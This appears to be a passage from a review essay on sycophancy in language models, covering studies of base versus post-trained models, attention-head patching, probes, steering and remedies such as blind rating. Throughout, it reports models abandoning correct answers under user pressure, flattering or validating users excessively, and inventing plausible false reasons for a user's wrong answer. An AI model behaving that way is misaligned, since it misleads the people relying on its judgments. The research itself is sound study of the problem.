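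A larger comparison found that post-training had the opposite effect. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on questions with one right and one plausible wrong answer. On questions where a base model and its instruction-tuned version both preferred the right answer, sentences favouring the wrong one changed 23.3% of the base models' answers and 16.3% of the instruction-tuned models'.

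De Marez and colleagues also separated firmness from push, under different names. Instruction tuning typically raised firmness by 10.75 in log-odds and the push by 2.67, so most answers became harder to overturn even though the user moved them further. The push did not detectably change relative to how widely each model's firmness varied. The benefit depended on model size. The instruction-tuned model was more robust in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

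Their test included a bribe, in which the user offered money for the wrong answer. A bribe provides no evidence that the answer is right, so if post-training had taught models to give people what they want, instruction-tuned models should have accepted it more often than base models. Both accepted it at nearly the same rate. This is only modest evidence against approval-seeking, because the offer also names the wrong answer, and because instruction-tuned models are firmer, which could hide a stronger tendency to please the user.

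The study did not test prompts that mention an answer without endorsing it. Its control sentences, such as a user's claim to be a professor, changed fewer than 1% of answers, and the researchers infer that endorsement causes the effect. But those controls don't name an answer, so they show that a user's status alone has little influence and leave open how much of the effect comes from copying.

### Cues that no user endorses

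Gupta and colleagues tested how seven cues affected models' answers. In all five instruction-tuned models, a wrong answer planted as the assistant's own changed more answers than the user's suggestion did. The planted answer overturned between 28% and 99% of right answers, compared with 13% to 43% for the suggestion. This is some evidence that post-training did not mainly teach models to please users, since that should have increased the influence of the user's suggestion more than that of the other cues.

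No user had endorsed the planted answer, so a model might repeat it through copying or through a learned habit of standing by its own answers. In most families, the irrelevant facts and wrong examples also had much more influence after post-training. Post-training may therefore have made these models use everything in the prompt more readily, including users' opinions. A model that learned to follow instructions and examples closely would look more sycophantic in a test that included only a user's suggestion.

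### The case against blaming preference optimization

*Don't Blame The Preferences* followed SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), whose developers have published their training stages. The researchers used SycEval to measure how often the models changed right answers to wrong ones after a rebuttal, and Perez's questions to measure agreement with opinions. They used ELEPHANT to score whether replies to personal questions validated users, avoided direct guidance or accepted doubtful assumptions. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

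| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal questions | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
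| Personal questions | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal questions | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference optimization raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In every row, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference optimization.

The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of preference optimization, because a model with no lean toward the user would score 50% on the opinion questions, not zero. Measured from that baseline, Tülu 3's lean was 34.8 points after SFT and 42.0 after preference optimization, so SFT still accounts for most of it (83%).

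The largest rise after SFT came in OLMo 3's final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when the model's agreement with opinions rose by 11.7 points. This stage is meant to reward answers that a program can check, and the study doesn't explain why it should make a model agree with people's politics.

### Why the two studies disagree about base models

The first three rows of the table seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, who found that base models mostly keep their answers when a user objects. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for Tülu 3. It gave up at most 20% of its answers in any firmness group in Yao and colleagues' study, but 59% in the study shown in the table.

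The objections were very different. "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" names no alternative, while every rebuttal in *Don't Blame The Preferences* named a specific wrong answer. Some also claimed expertise, gave an invented explanation or cited an invented paper. Half of the rebuttals came before the model had answered, so they tested deference to a claim in the prompt rather than capitulation. When Yao and colleagues' user named an alternative in the second turn, the same base model switched about half the time, which is close to 59%.

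The format also encouraged base models to change their answers. When an answer was followed by a rebuttal, the base model's prompt ended with "Revised Answer:", and a document with that heading usually goes on to give a different answer. A base model that continued the document accurately would count as giving in to the user.

Finally, a judge model counted any change from a correct answer to an incorrect one, whether or not the new answer matched the one in the rebuttal. Half of the questions were mathematical word problems, and a weak model can get one right and then get it wrong on a second attempt. To measure how often this happens, the researchers would have needed a second turn in which the user made a neutral remark.

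In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) had the user make such a remark: "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." After the first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B had an average probability of 46% of abandoning the earlier verdict in response. The questions were different from those behind the 78.4% in the table, so the 46% can't simply be subtracted from it, but part of that 78.4% may well be instability.

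### Preference optimization changes some models more than others

Differences in the objections may also explain why results for OLMo 3 disagree. Blank and colleagues found that its capitulation emerged during DPO, but its score in the table above rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% at that stage. Their objections usually named no alternative and gave no reasons, so the SFT checkpoint resisted most of them and had more room to get worse. The rebuttals used for the table included invented evidence and already worked on most of the SFT checkpoint's correct answers.

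The rise at this stage also occurs with methods other than DPO. Blank and colleagues trained the same SFT checkpoint with six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected replies, and each produced at least as much capitulation as DPO. But in Tülu 3, two separate studies found that capitulation or yielding to rebuttals fell during DPO. Preference optimization can therefore push a model in either direction, depending on the data. Nobody can infer from these results whether preference optimization made an assistant more or less sycophantic if its training stages are secret.

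### The same average on different questions

The largest study of training stages covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Huang and Cai gave each model a short moral account, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another. The user replied with an opinion, a bare challenge or the neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

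They measured capitulation to an opinion as:

capitulation = chance of abandoning the verdict after an opposing opinion − the same chance after the neutral remark

The design also limits the effect of copying. An opinion against the verdict "wrong" appeared both as "this was acceptable" and as "this was not wrong". The second version repeats the assistant's word, so copying should favour the existing verdict. Averaging the two versions removes much of the advantage an answer gets from being named.

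In most lineages, capitulation was present before post-training, although it appeared at different times. In OLMo-3 7B, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of a late stage of pretraining, when the developers added data containing instructions. In K2-Horizon, it was present from the first available checkpoint. In Apertus, an open Swiss model, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, capitulation in the base and released models typically differed by 0.11, in either direction.

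A moral account had only two possible verdicts, so an objection to one implied the other. This may explain why the result looks like another conflict with the finding that base models resist bare objections. Similarly, Yao and colleagues found that base models largely kept their answers on questions with more options, but not on the dataset with two-option questions.

Huang and Cai then asked whether a model gives in on the same questions throughout its training. If post-training simply amplified a habit of the base model, the questions on which the base model was most easily swayed should also be the ones on which the released model gives in. They tried to predict how much each question swayed a released model, first from how an earlier checkpoint behaved without pressure, and then with that checkpoint's response to pressure added:

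improvement = 1 − (error with the response to pressure / error without it)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the earlier checkpoint's response to pressure did not improve prediction. In six released models whose base models had also been post-trained in other ways, the base model's response to opinions scored at most 0.15, and the released model's own DPO checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98. A model post-trained differently from the same base scored at most 0.44.

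In the peanut account, for example, an opposing opinion raised the chance that Hermes-3 would abandon its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's instruction-tuned model, which comes from the same Llama-3.1 base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

A base model and its descendant can have similar average scores but give in on different questions, so a similar average is weak evidence that the descendant inherited its behaviour. The test does not rule out some inheritance, because it excludes whatever the earlier checkpoint's behaviour without pressure already predicts. Models that skipped SFT also stayed closer to their base. For five OLMo-3 models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the base model scored between 0.33 and 0.94 with all kinds of pressure combined.

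### Base models that have learned from assistants

The argument from base models assumes that human approval has not influenced them, which was a safer assumption in 2022 than it is now. OLMo-3 began to capitulate more often when its developers added instruction data during pretraining. Qwen2.5's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may be why the Qwen2.5 base model followed their cues so often, though they couldn't test the idea.

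A base model could learn to agree from such text, just as an assistant can from example replies during SFT. So if a recent base model is sycophantic, preference optimization of that model can't be the cause, but human approval may still have influenced it indirectly. Older base models and those with published training text are better evidence on this point. Instruction-style text in pretraining doesn't always have this effect, though. Apertus also had it, and its capitulation stayed low until SFT.

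### Small models and short answers

Most of these results come from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. A few checks used models with up to 72 billion, but the companies behind the most capable assistants don't publish checkpoints from each stage of training. Most of the tests also scored a single letter or word that the model gave without reasoning first. A model that works through a problem might correct for an initial push toward an answer, or find reasons to agree with it.

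The personal questions in *Don't Blame The Preferences* are the main exception, because the models replied at length. On open-ended requests for advice, the share of replies that offered emotional validation rose after SFT from 26% to 84% in OLMo 3 and from 30% to 65% in Tülu 3. Preference optimization then raised it to 90% in OLMo 3 and lowered it to 61% in Tülu 3. Human replies to the same requests offered validation 19% of the time.

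Many of the base models' replies were incoherent, which exaggerates the rise. Among only the coherent replies, the base figures were 47% for OLMo 3 and 44% for Tülu 3. Validation still increases substantially at SFT, and it resembles praising someone's essay more than switching from A to B on an exam question does. But validation is a matter of tone, so a model could become much kinder to the manager during SFT without moving its rating any further toward the manager's 7. None of these studies compared ratings made with and without the user's own rating.

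## What happens inside the network

Comparing training stages shows when a model begins to side with its users, but not how the manager's 7 influences the model's rating. To find that out, researchers have to trace how the network processes the 7.

At every position in a text, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which works like a running total. In each layer, the attention heads add information from earlier positions. Then the layer's *MLP*, which processes each position separately, adds more. After the last layer, the total at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token, such as the rating.

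### Patching, probes and steering

In the essay example, a researcher could use activation patching to test a single attention head in three steps:

1. Run the prompt without the manager's 7 and record what the head adds at the final position.
2. Run the prompt with the 7.
3. Run the prompt with the 7 again, but replace what the head adds with the recorded version.

If the rating falls back from 6.5 toward 5, the head was helping to carry the manager's influence. Researchers usually report how much of the shift the patch undoes:

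share undone = (patched log-odds − log-odds with opinion) / (log-odds without opinion − log-odds with opinion)

In the two-grade example, the log-odds in favour of the 5 were 2.2 without the opinion and −1.1 with it. A patch that brought them to −0.1 would undo 1.0 of the 3.3 drop, or about 30%.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's internal state, such as whether the model is about to give in. *Steering* changes that state while the model runs. Researchers find a direction, for instance by subtracting the average state in firm replies from the average state in sycophantic ones. They then add or subtract some of that direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

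A probe can detect sycophancy in a part of the network where steering doesn't reduce it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models factual questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" In Gemma-3-4B, probes on the MLP output distinguished sycophantic replies from firm ones with up to 97% accuracy, but steering the MLP with the probe's direction didn't help. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer.

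| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, probe's direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP, probe's direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |

The MLP contained information about the coming reply, but changing its activations along the probe's direction had little effect on what the model did, and a random direction worked just as well. A probe can therefore detect sycophancy without finding its cause.

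### How a stated opinion reaches the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the route. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct science questions in three versions. In their example, the right answer is helium, option D.

- The plain prompt contains only the question, and the model answers D.
- The opinion prompt adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, and the model answers B.
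- The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but exchanges the letters of helium and hydrogen, so the model answers B and is right.

Both changes turn a D into a B, but only one involves a user. A component that matters in both cases probably helps select answers in general, while one that matters only in the opinion prompt probably handles the opinion.

The researchers first patched the whole state at the final position, one layer at a time. Patching from the plain run into the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17 of 32. Patching into the opinion run began to restore the right answer around layer 12. So information about the opinion arrives at the final position several layers before the model selects an answer.

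The logit lens misses this early signal because it shows only information already in the form of an answer. Wang and colleagues used it to find the layer where the user's answer takes over, so their analysis could not show when the opinion first arrives.

Chen and colleagues next patched individual heads and found two groups. The first, which they call *opinion heads*, are before layer 17 and matter mainly when the prompt contains an opinion. The second, *answer retrieval heads*, are at layer 17 or later and matter in both altered prompts. Probes supported this division. Probes on the opinion heads' output could identify the answer the user had named but recovered little about the right one, while probes on the retrieval heads' output could identify whichever answer the model was about to give.

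Patching four opinion heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The rate started at 100% because the researchers kept only the questions on which the opinion had changed a right answer to a wrong one. At least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed the model's answer on 32.8% of all the questions it reliably answered correctly.

Other models spread the signal more widely. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, patching ten heads lowered the rate to 18.6%. In Gemma-2-9B, patching ten heads lowered it to 23.0%, and patching twenty lowered it to 13.1%.

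Ablation is cruder than patching because it removes everything a head does, including functions unrelated to the opinion. Even so, switching off a single opinion head in Llama raised accuracy on the opinion prompts by as much as 44 percentage points, and none of these ablations lowered accuracy on the plain prompts by more than 6 points.

### More than repeating a word

These heads could simply be induction heads copying the letter B. To check, Chen and colleagues gave the model random sequences of tokens, each repeated once. They scored every head on how well it found the next token in the first copy and how much it raised that token's probability. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads scored in the top 5% on both measures, and none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them.

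A second test removed the shared words by having the user describe the answer as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of naming hydrogen or its letter. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before. The overlap was also eight of ten for trivia questions without lettered options, and when the user proposed a wrong answer after the model had given the right one.

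To find out what the opinion heads pass on, the researchers then took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into an unrelated one. If the output contained the user's answer itself, that answer should have become more likely in the new setting. This happened with retrieval heads, but opinion heads had only about a fifth of that effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that an opinion head mostly passes on a reference, something like "the answer the user named", which later heads use to look up the answer in the prompt.

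This is good evidence that the heads do more than repeat a token. It is weaker evidence against copying in the broader sense, where an answer becomes more likely because the prompt mentions it, regardless of who it is attributed to. The experiments did not test a bare mention, a randomly chosen option or a third party's opinion. In Yao and colleagues' tests, a bare mention accounted for much of the effect. If a bare mention worked through the same heads, they would be carrying a reference to any option the prompt singles out, and "opinion heads" would be a misleading name.

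Running the same patches with a bare mention would settle this. Nobody seems to have compared the opinion heads with the entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, and that comparison would also help.

### An objection that names no answer

When the user only objected ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), just four of the ten heads with the strongest effects were the same as when the user proposed an answer. The correlation between the heads' effects in the two situations was 0.27.

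When the user proposed an answer, some of the new heads helped the model keep its original one, but under a bare objection the same heads helped overturn it. Probes could read the original, correct answer from several of these heads after the objection. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress that answer, leaving the model to find another. Restoring the heads' earlier output through patching brought the correct answer back, which supports the inference.

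The finding rests mainly on Llama, where an objection overturned 38.6% of the answers the model reliably got right. The rate was 10.7% in Mistral, where the heads also largely differed. In Gemma it was only 0.8%, which left 12 examples, too few to analyse.

Genadi and colleagues found that in Gemma-3-4B, the attention heads most closely linked to capitulation attended mostly to the later part of the conversation, which included the user's doubt and the model's own apology. Writing an opening such as "You are right to question me" may therefore make the model more likely to change its answer. But attention patterns show only where a head takes information from, and the researchers treat them as correlations.

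In several model families, base models moved toward an answer that a user named ("I gave it a 7") but kept their own answer after a bare objection ("Are you sure?"). Post-trained models often changed their answers in both cases. This difference would be easier to explain if the two kinds of pressure work through partly different heads, because training could then strengthen one response without the other.

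### A pathway that base models already have

Chen and colleagues repeated the patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's base model. A base model has no fixed convention about who "I" refers to, so for this comparison they replaced the user's opinion with a plain assertion, "The answer is (B)", for both models.

The base and post-trained models shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest retrieval heads. Post-training hardly changed the retrieval heads, which each undid about 12% of the shift on average in both models. But the ten early heads that were strongest after post-training each undid 11.6% on average, up from 5.1% in the base model.

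Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing pathway instead of building a new one. The doubling probably overstates the change, because the researchers picked the heads that were strongest in the post-trained model, and some may rank highly partly by chance. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger after post-training. Each effect is also measured as a share of that model's shift, so a larger effect means that these heads account for more of the opinion's influence, even if the opinion moved the model no further overall.

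This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models already rank sources much as their post-trained versions do, but it also makes the cause harder to identify. Raters who prefer agreeable replies could have strengthened these heads, since a stronger pathway for the user's answer is one way to produce more agreement. Training a model to make better use of whatever its prompt contains could also have strengthened them. This second explanation has some support because the assertion in this comparison was not attributed to anyone in particular, and because Gupta and colleagues found that irrelevant facts had more influence after post-training in most model families.

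### Recognising that someone is being addressed

A base model continues a document, while an assistant replies to somebody. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, suspected that this difference helps explain sycophancy. They looked for features that indicate an addressee using *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands.

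To find the features, they compared the model's internal state under pairs of prompts with the same content but different cues:

- the chat format from the model's own training, or an unfamiliar format
- an instruction to respond to the user, or an instruction to continue the text
- a view introduced with "I think", or the same view attributed to a friend or colleague

For each cue, researchers removed two features from the models' weights: the one that increased most when the addressee was clearer and the one that decreased most. In most cases, this made the models worse at working out who the next message in a four-person chat was meant for. This was true of base models too, so pretraining had already taught them to recognise an addressee.

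Steering changed sycophancy more reliably after post-training than before. The researchers counted a test as successful if steering a feature significantly changed a measure of sycophancy in the expected direction. In the post-trained models, 58 of 60 tests succeeded for Gemma-2-9B and 54 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the base models, none of 32 succeeded for Gemma and 4 of 32 for Llama. Steering random features at the same strength had no comparable effect on the post-trained models.

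The most powerful features came from the instruction to respond to the user. The table shows the effect of using them to weaken or strengthen the sense of an addressee. The second measure covers users whom other people had judged to be in the wrong. It is the rate at which the model validated them minus the rate at which human replies did, in percentage points.

| Model and measure | Weakened | No steering | Strengthened |
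|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: right answers abandoned after an objection | 74% | 75% | 85% |
| Llama: right answers abandoned after an objection | 67% | 72% | 75% |
| Gemma: extra validation | 41 | 50 | 81 |
| Llama: extra validation | 25 | 50 | 62 |

Validation changed far more than factual answers did. The steering also lowered Gemma's accuracy by 5 points before any objection, so damage from the steering may explain part of the increase in abandoned answers.

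The comparison between base and post-trained models also has a weakness. The researchers searched for the steering strength that had the largest effect without lowering accuracy much, and for most features this was much lower in the base models. The feature that strengthened Gemma's representation of an addressee was steered at a strength of 7 in the base model and 70 in the post-trained one. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the features came from different autoencoders, but it's uncertain whether the base models were steered as strongly.

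Sun and colleagues partly addressed this by adding the same feature, taken from the base model, to both the base and post-trained models. The user stated a wrong answer and asked, "Am I right?" Steering raised the rate of "yes" by 36 points in post-trained Gemma and by 2.5 points in its base model. In Llama, the rate barely changed in either version. But on both exam questions and personal conflicts, the log-odds of agreeing rose by 1.3 to 5.2 in the post-trained models and changed by at most about 0.1 in the base models. The user was always wrong, though, so a feature that made a model say "yes" more often to anything would have produced the same result on the exam questions.

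In a final experiment, the researchers trained two Gemma base models to address "John" instead of the usual "user", then gave that role to people with other names. The larger model abandoned 55% of its right answers for John and 54% for the others, and it validated them equally often. Much of this behaviour was present after supervised fine-tuning alone. The habit evidently attaches to the role of the person addressed, not to the name used in training. However, a name is weak evidence of how reliable someone is, so a model that treats John and Maria alike could still give a professor more weight than a beginner.

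### What steering leaves open

The addressee features are the internal evidence that comes closest to showing approval-seeking, because making the model's reply more clearly directed at someone made it more agreeable. But replying to someone also involves being polite, following instructions and speaking as an assistant. If post-training taught the model to be agreeable in conversations, anything that made the prompt seem more like a conversation would make the model more agreeable, whatever the particular user wanted to hear.

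The same problem affects any direction researchers find by comparing two sets of prompts. Suppose they compare prompts with and without the manager's 7, and adding the resulting direction to the model's activations on a new prompt raises the rating. The two sets differed in whether they contained a number, whether someone had judged the essay, and whether that person would read the reply, and the direction may reflect any of these differences. It would raise the rating whether the model had been copying, weighing evidence or seeking approval, so calling it a "sycophancy direction" doesn't narrow down the cause.

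Steering can also produce a behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, so it may not show how the behaviour usually arises. Patching is less prone to this problem because it uses states from real runs.

A direction doesn't show how the model acquired it either, because predicting text, imitating example replies and learning from human preferences could all produce the same direction. Comparing checkpoints can show when the direction appeared or began to matter more, but it may not show why, because several things usually change between checkpoints.

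A more revealing experiment would use steering in the case of the manager who gave a careful 7 but would welcome a lower rating. If strengthening the addressee feature lowered the model's rating, the feature would be helping the model give people what they want. If the rating rose toward 7 instead, the feature would be triggering a fixed habit of agreement.

### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, asked whether different kinds of sycophancy share a direction. They used simple sums and facts that the models knew. For instance, a user might claim that 18 − 12 is 5, and the reply might agree or not, with or without a compliment such as "You are brilliant." They calculated separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user.

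In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout the network. Steering toward false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and typically changed the other two behaviours by no more than about 1 point. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points but also changed another behaviour by 7.9.

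The split between true and false agreement doesn't count against a mere tendency to echo the user, although Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that it does. The models had learned the facts, so their internal states could differ between true and false claims even if they repeated both only by copying. The researchers leave open how false agreement relates to broader notions such as honesty.

The separation of praise is more useful here, because it means an assistant's warmth toward the manager is a poor guide to whether the manager has influenced the rating. Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" with a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction calculated from mixed examples overlaps with several behaviours, so its success doesn't show that those behaviours have a single cause.

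Praise also varies greatly with the task. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) counted praise as excessive when it exceeded what the quality of a user's contribution and the user's expected ability warranted. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning. These labels are partly a matter of taste, and two experienced teachers agreed with them only moderately, but such disagreements are far too small to explain the gap. The moral reasoning figure is probably the better guide to how the model treats essays, which are more like moral arguments than chemistry questions.

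### Whether the model still has the right answer

When a model agrees with a false claim, it may not have detected the error, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation. In twelve open models, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and then by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared on both lists. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements stayed at about 70%.

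The heads Pandey found seem to help a model resist a mistaken user. Ablating Chen and colleagues' opinion heads has the opposite effect, making the model less sycophantic. The researchers found the two groups with different comparisons. Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones, which picks out heads that respond to falsehood, while Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, which picks out heads that carry the opinion.

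The word "know" in Pandey's title refers to a measurable difference between true and false statements, and Pandey says it isn't a claim about intent. The shared heads are also a poor predictor of sycophancy. When Meta updated the post-training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model, sycophancy fell about tenfold but most of these heads remained. On contested questions with no right answer, the models used many of the same heads but in an unrelated direction, so the signal that a factual claim is wrong may have no counterpart when a model judges an essay.

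Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They added a wrong answer to medical exam questions and attributed it to people ranging from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. Higher-ranked people had more influence, as in the team's earlier work. They trained probes to read the right answer from runs without the added line, then applied the probes to runs in which the physician's opinion had changed the model's answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, and the researchers conclude that the physician's opinion erases the right answer.

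Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a probe that scores 5% is consistently reading the physician's answer instead. This would happen if the probe had learned to read whichever answer the model is about to give. The right answer might still be present in another form. To test whether it was erased, the researchers would need to train new probes on the runs that include the physician. One of their examples is also evidence against erasure. When asked to reason aloud about a patient with diabetes, Gemma worked out the correct direction of the test results and then chose the physician's option, which contradicted them.

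Joswin and colleagues locate the takeover at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma. Chen and colleagues found that the same two models begin to retrieve any answer at all at these same layers, whether or not the prompt includes an opinion. The physician's influence had probably reached the final position earlier, in a form that the logit lens can't show.

Joswin and colleagues also looked for a general signal that makes the model trust a source more. For each question, they subtracted the model's internal state without the physician from its state with the physician. Adding this difference to the run without the physician reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers. Adding the average difference across all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than adding a random direction. They conclude that no general "trust more" direction exists.

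At that depth, though, the state already contains a particular answer. The physician endorsed A on some questions and C on others, so averaging across questions would largely cancel that information. A general signal for trust could exist in earlier layers, before the network has turned the physician's opinion into a letter. Finding one would support the evidence-weighing explanation, especially if its strength followed a source's stated record of accuracy and not just a title.

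### Agreement that builds during reasoning

All of these experiments examine a model at or near the moment it answers. Reasoning models can write hundreds of words first, and Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences in that reasoning where the model commits to the user's view. Duszenko calls these sentences "anchors", but they are unrelated to anchoring on a number seen beforehand.

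Duszenko put science questions to four models with up to 8 billion parameters, at the end of a conversation designed to create sympathy. In one, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested a wrong answer about tidal waves to a question about the edges of tectonic plates. To measure the importance of each sentence in the model's reasoning, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if the share of right answers was at least 50 percentage points lower after it.

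In the tsunami conversation, the model initially favoured the right answer. Its fifth sentence mentioned the user's village and leaned toward the user's suggestion, and the log-odds of the right answer fell from +5.4 to −2.4. In the Llama-based model, 87% of the reasoning traces that ended in agreement contained at least one sentence with an effect this large in either direction, compared with 13% of those that ended correctly. The sycophantic anchors tended to come early, most often 5% to 15% of the way through.

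Probes could barely predict an anchor from the model's state at the end of the prompt, with accuracies of 55% to 68% where guessing would give 50%. By the end of the anchor sentence, accuracy was 73% to 78%. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during reasoning and isn't determined in advance by the prompt.

The repeated completions support this conclusion better than the probes do, because they show that the same prompt can lead to either outcome. A simple probe at the end of the prompt might miss a tendency that is already there, and once the model has written part of a sentence, a probe may just be picking up the words themselves. In the Falcon model, a classifier given only the text scored 76%, compared with 67% for the probe. In the Llama-based model, the probe scored 92% and the text classifier 77%, so in that model at least, the probe was detecting something beyond the words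 themselves.

If a model reasons before it rates an essay, patching at the end of the prompt could miss much of the manager's influence. The model might start at 5 and reach 6.5 only after writing a few sentences about the essay's strengths.

Those sentences might not show why the rating had changed. Duszenko had another language model sort the anchors from the Llama-based model by type. The largest group, 41%, contained plausible but false reasons for the user's answer, and only 6% put supporting the user ahead of being correct. These figures don't rule out approval-seeking, because a model that had learned to agree could also have learned to justify its agreement with reasons about the subject.

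## Which remedies act on which cause

A manager who wants an independent rating of the essay can leave the 7 out of the prompt, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend for judge models. This remedy works whatever the cause. Most other remedies keep the prior choice in the prompt and try to weaken its influence. They may act on one cause but not another, and few of the studies behind them checked which cause they act on.

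### Judging blind and then updating

Leaving out the 7 also throws away whatever the manager knows about the essay or the job. A company could keep that information by working in two steps:

1. The model rates the essay without seeing the manager's rating, and a program saves the result.
2. The program combines the two ratings with a formula that gives more weight to whoever has been more accurate in the past.

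Suppose the model's blind ratings are typically off by 1 point and the manager's by 1.5. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, each rating's weight should be 1 divided by the square of its typical error:

combined rating = (5 / 1² + 7 / 1.5²) / (1 / 1² + 1 / 1.5²) ≈ 5.6

When the prompt included the manager's rating of 7, the model answered 6.5. If the model's and the manager's errors had a correlation of 0.5, the manager's rating would add less information, and the best combined rating would be only about 5.3. To estimate these figures, the company needs past essays whose quality it later learned, and many companies won't have them.

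Asking the model to do the second step would be easier, but it would bring back all three causes. In Cohen and Hage-Youssef's pricing experiment, Claude adopted a suggested price far more often when the suggestion came after its own answer, along with a question about whether it was sure. But a formula can't account for reasons. If the manager says that the third paragraph comes from a textbook, the model should probably consider that. The company could pass on the reason, withhold the number and ask for a fresh rating. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on essays.

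The user also has to see the blind verdict. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent judgments of personal conflicts with their replies to the person who described the conflict. Models that had independently judged the person to be in the wrong often left this out of the reply, and either supported the person or took no position. This gap doesn't prove approval-seeking, because replying to someone is a different task from classifying a story. But it is a good reason for a company to show users the saved rating rather than a message the model writes about it.

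Researchers can also hide only which opinion is the user's. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models read two sides of a dispute, one labelled as the user's, and chose a side. Some prompts told the model to ignore the label or to answer as if it didn't know which side was the user's. In the blinded version, both sides came from third parties. The blinded answers show what a model would say if it really didn't know, so researchers can use them to check whether the instructions work.

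For the essay, a prompt could give a 7 and a 4 from two unnamed raters. The model then couldn't favour the manager, but it could still copy either number. If the manager is the better judge, the model would also lose that information.

### Telling the model to resist

Instructions and rewording have mixed results when the prior choice stays in the prompt. Telling GPT-4o to ignore a hint barely helped, and showing GPT-4 two opposed anchors helped only when they were wrong by similar amounts. Warning a judge model removed the effect of the exact earlier score but didn't reduce the overall drop in scores. Dubois and colleagues found that rewriting the user's assertion as a question worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

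Shapira and colleagues tested whether instructions against sycophancy reduce only deference to the user. They gave four commercial models and two open ones system prompts that discouraged sycophancy and mentioned only the user. The models then followed users less, but they also followed experts, textbooks and tools less. Across models and prompts, larger drops in deference to users came with larger drops in deference to reliable sources. The correlation was 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones, where the researchers also tried steering.

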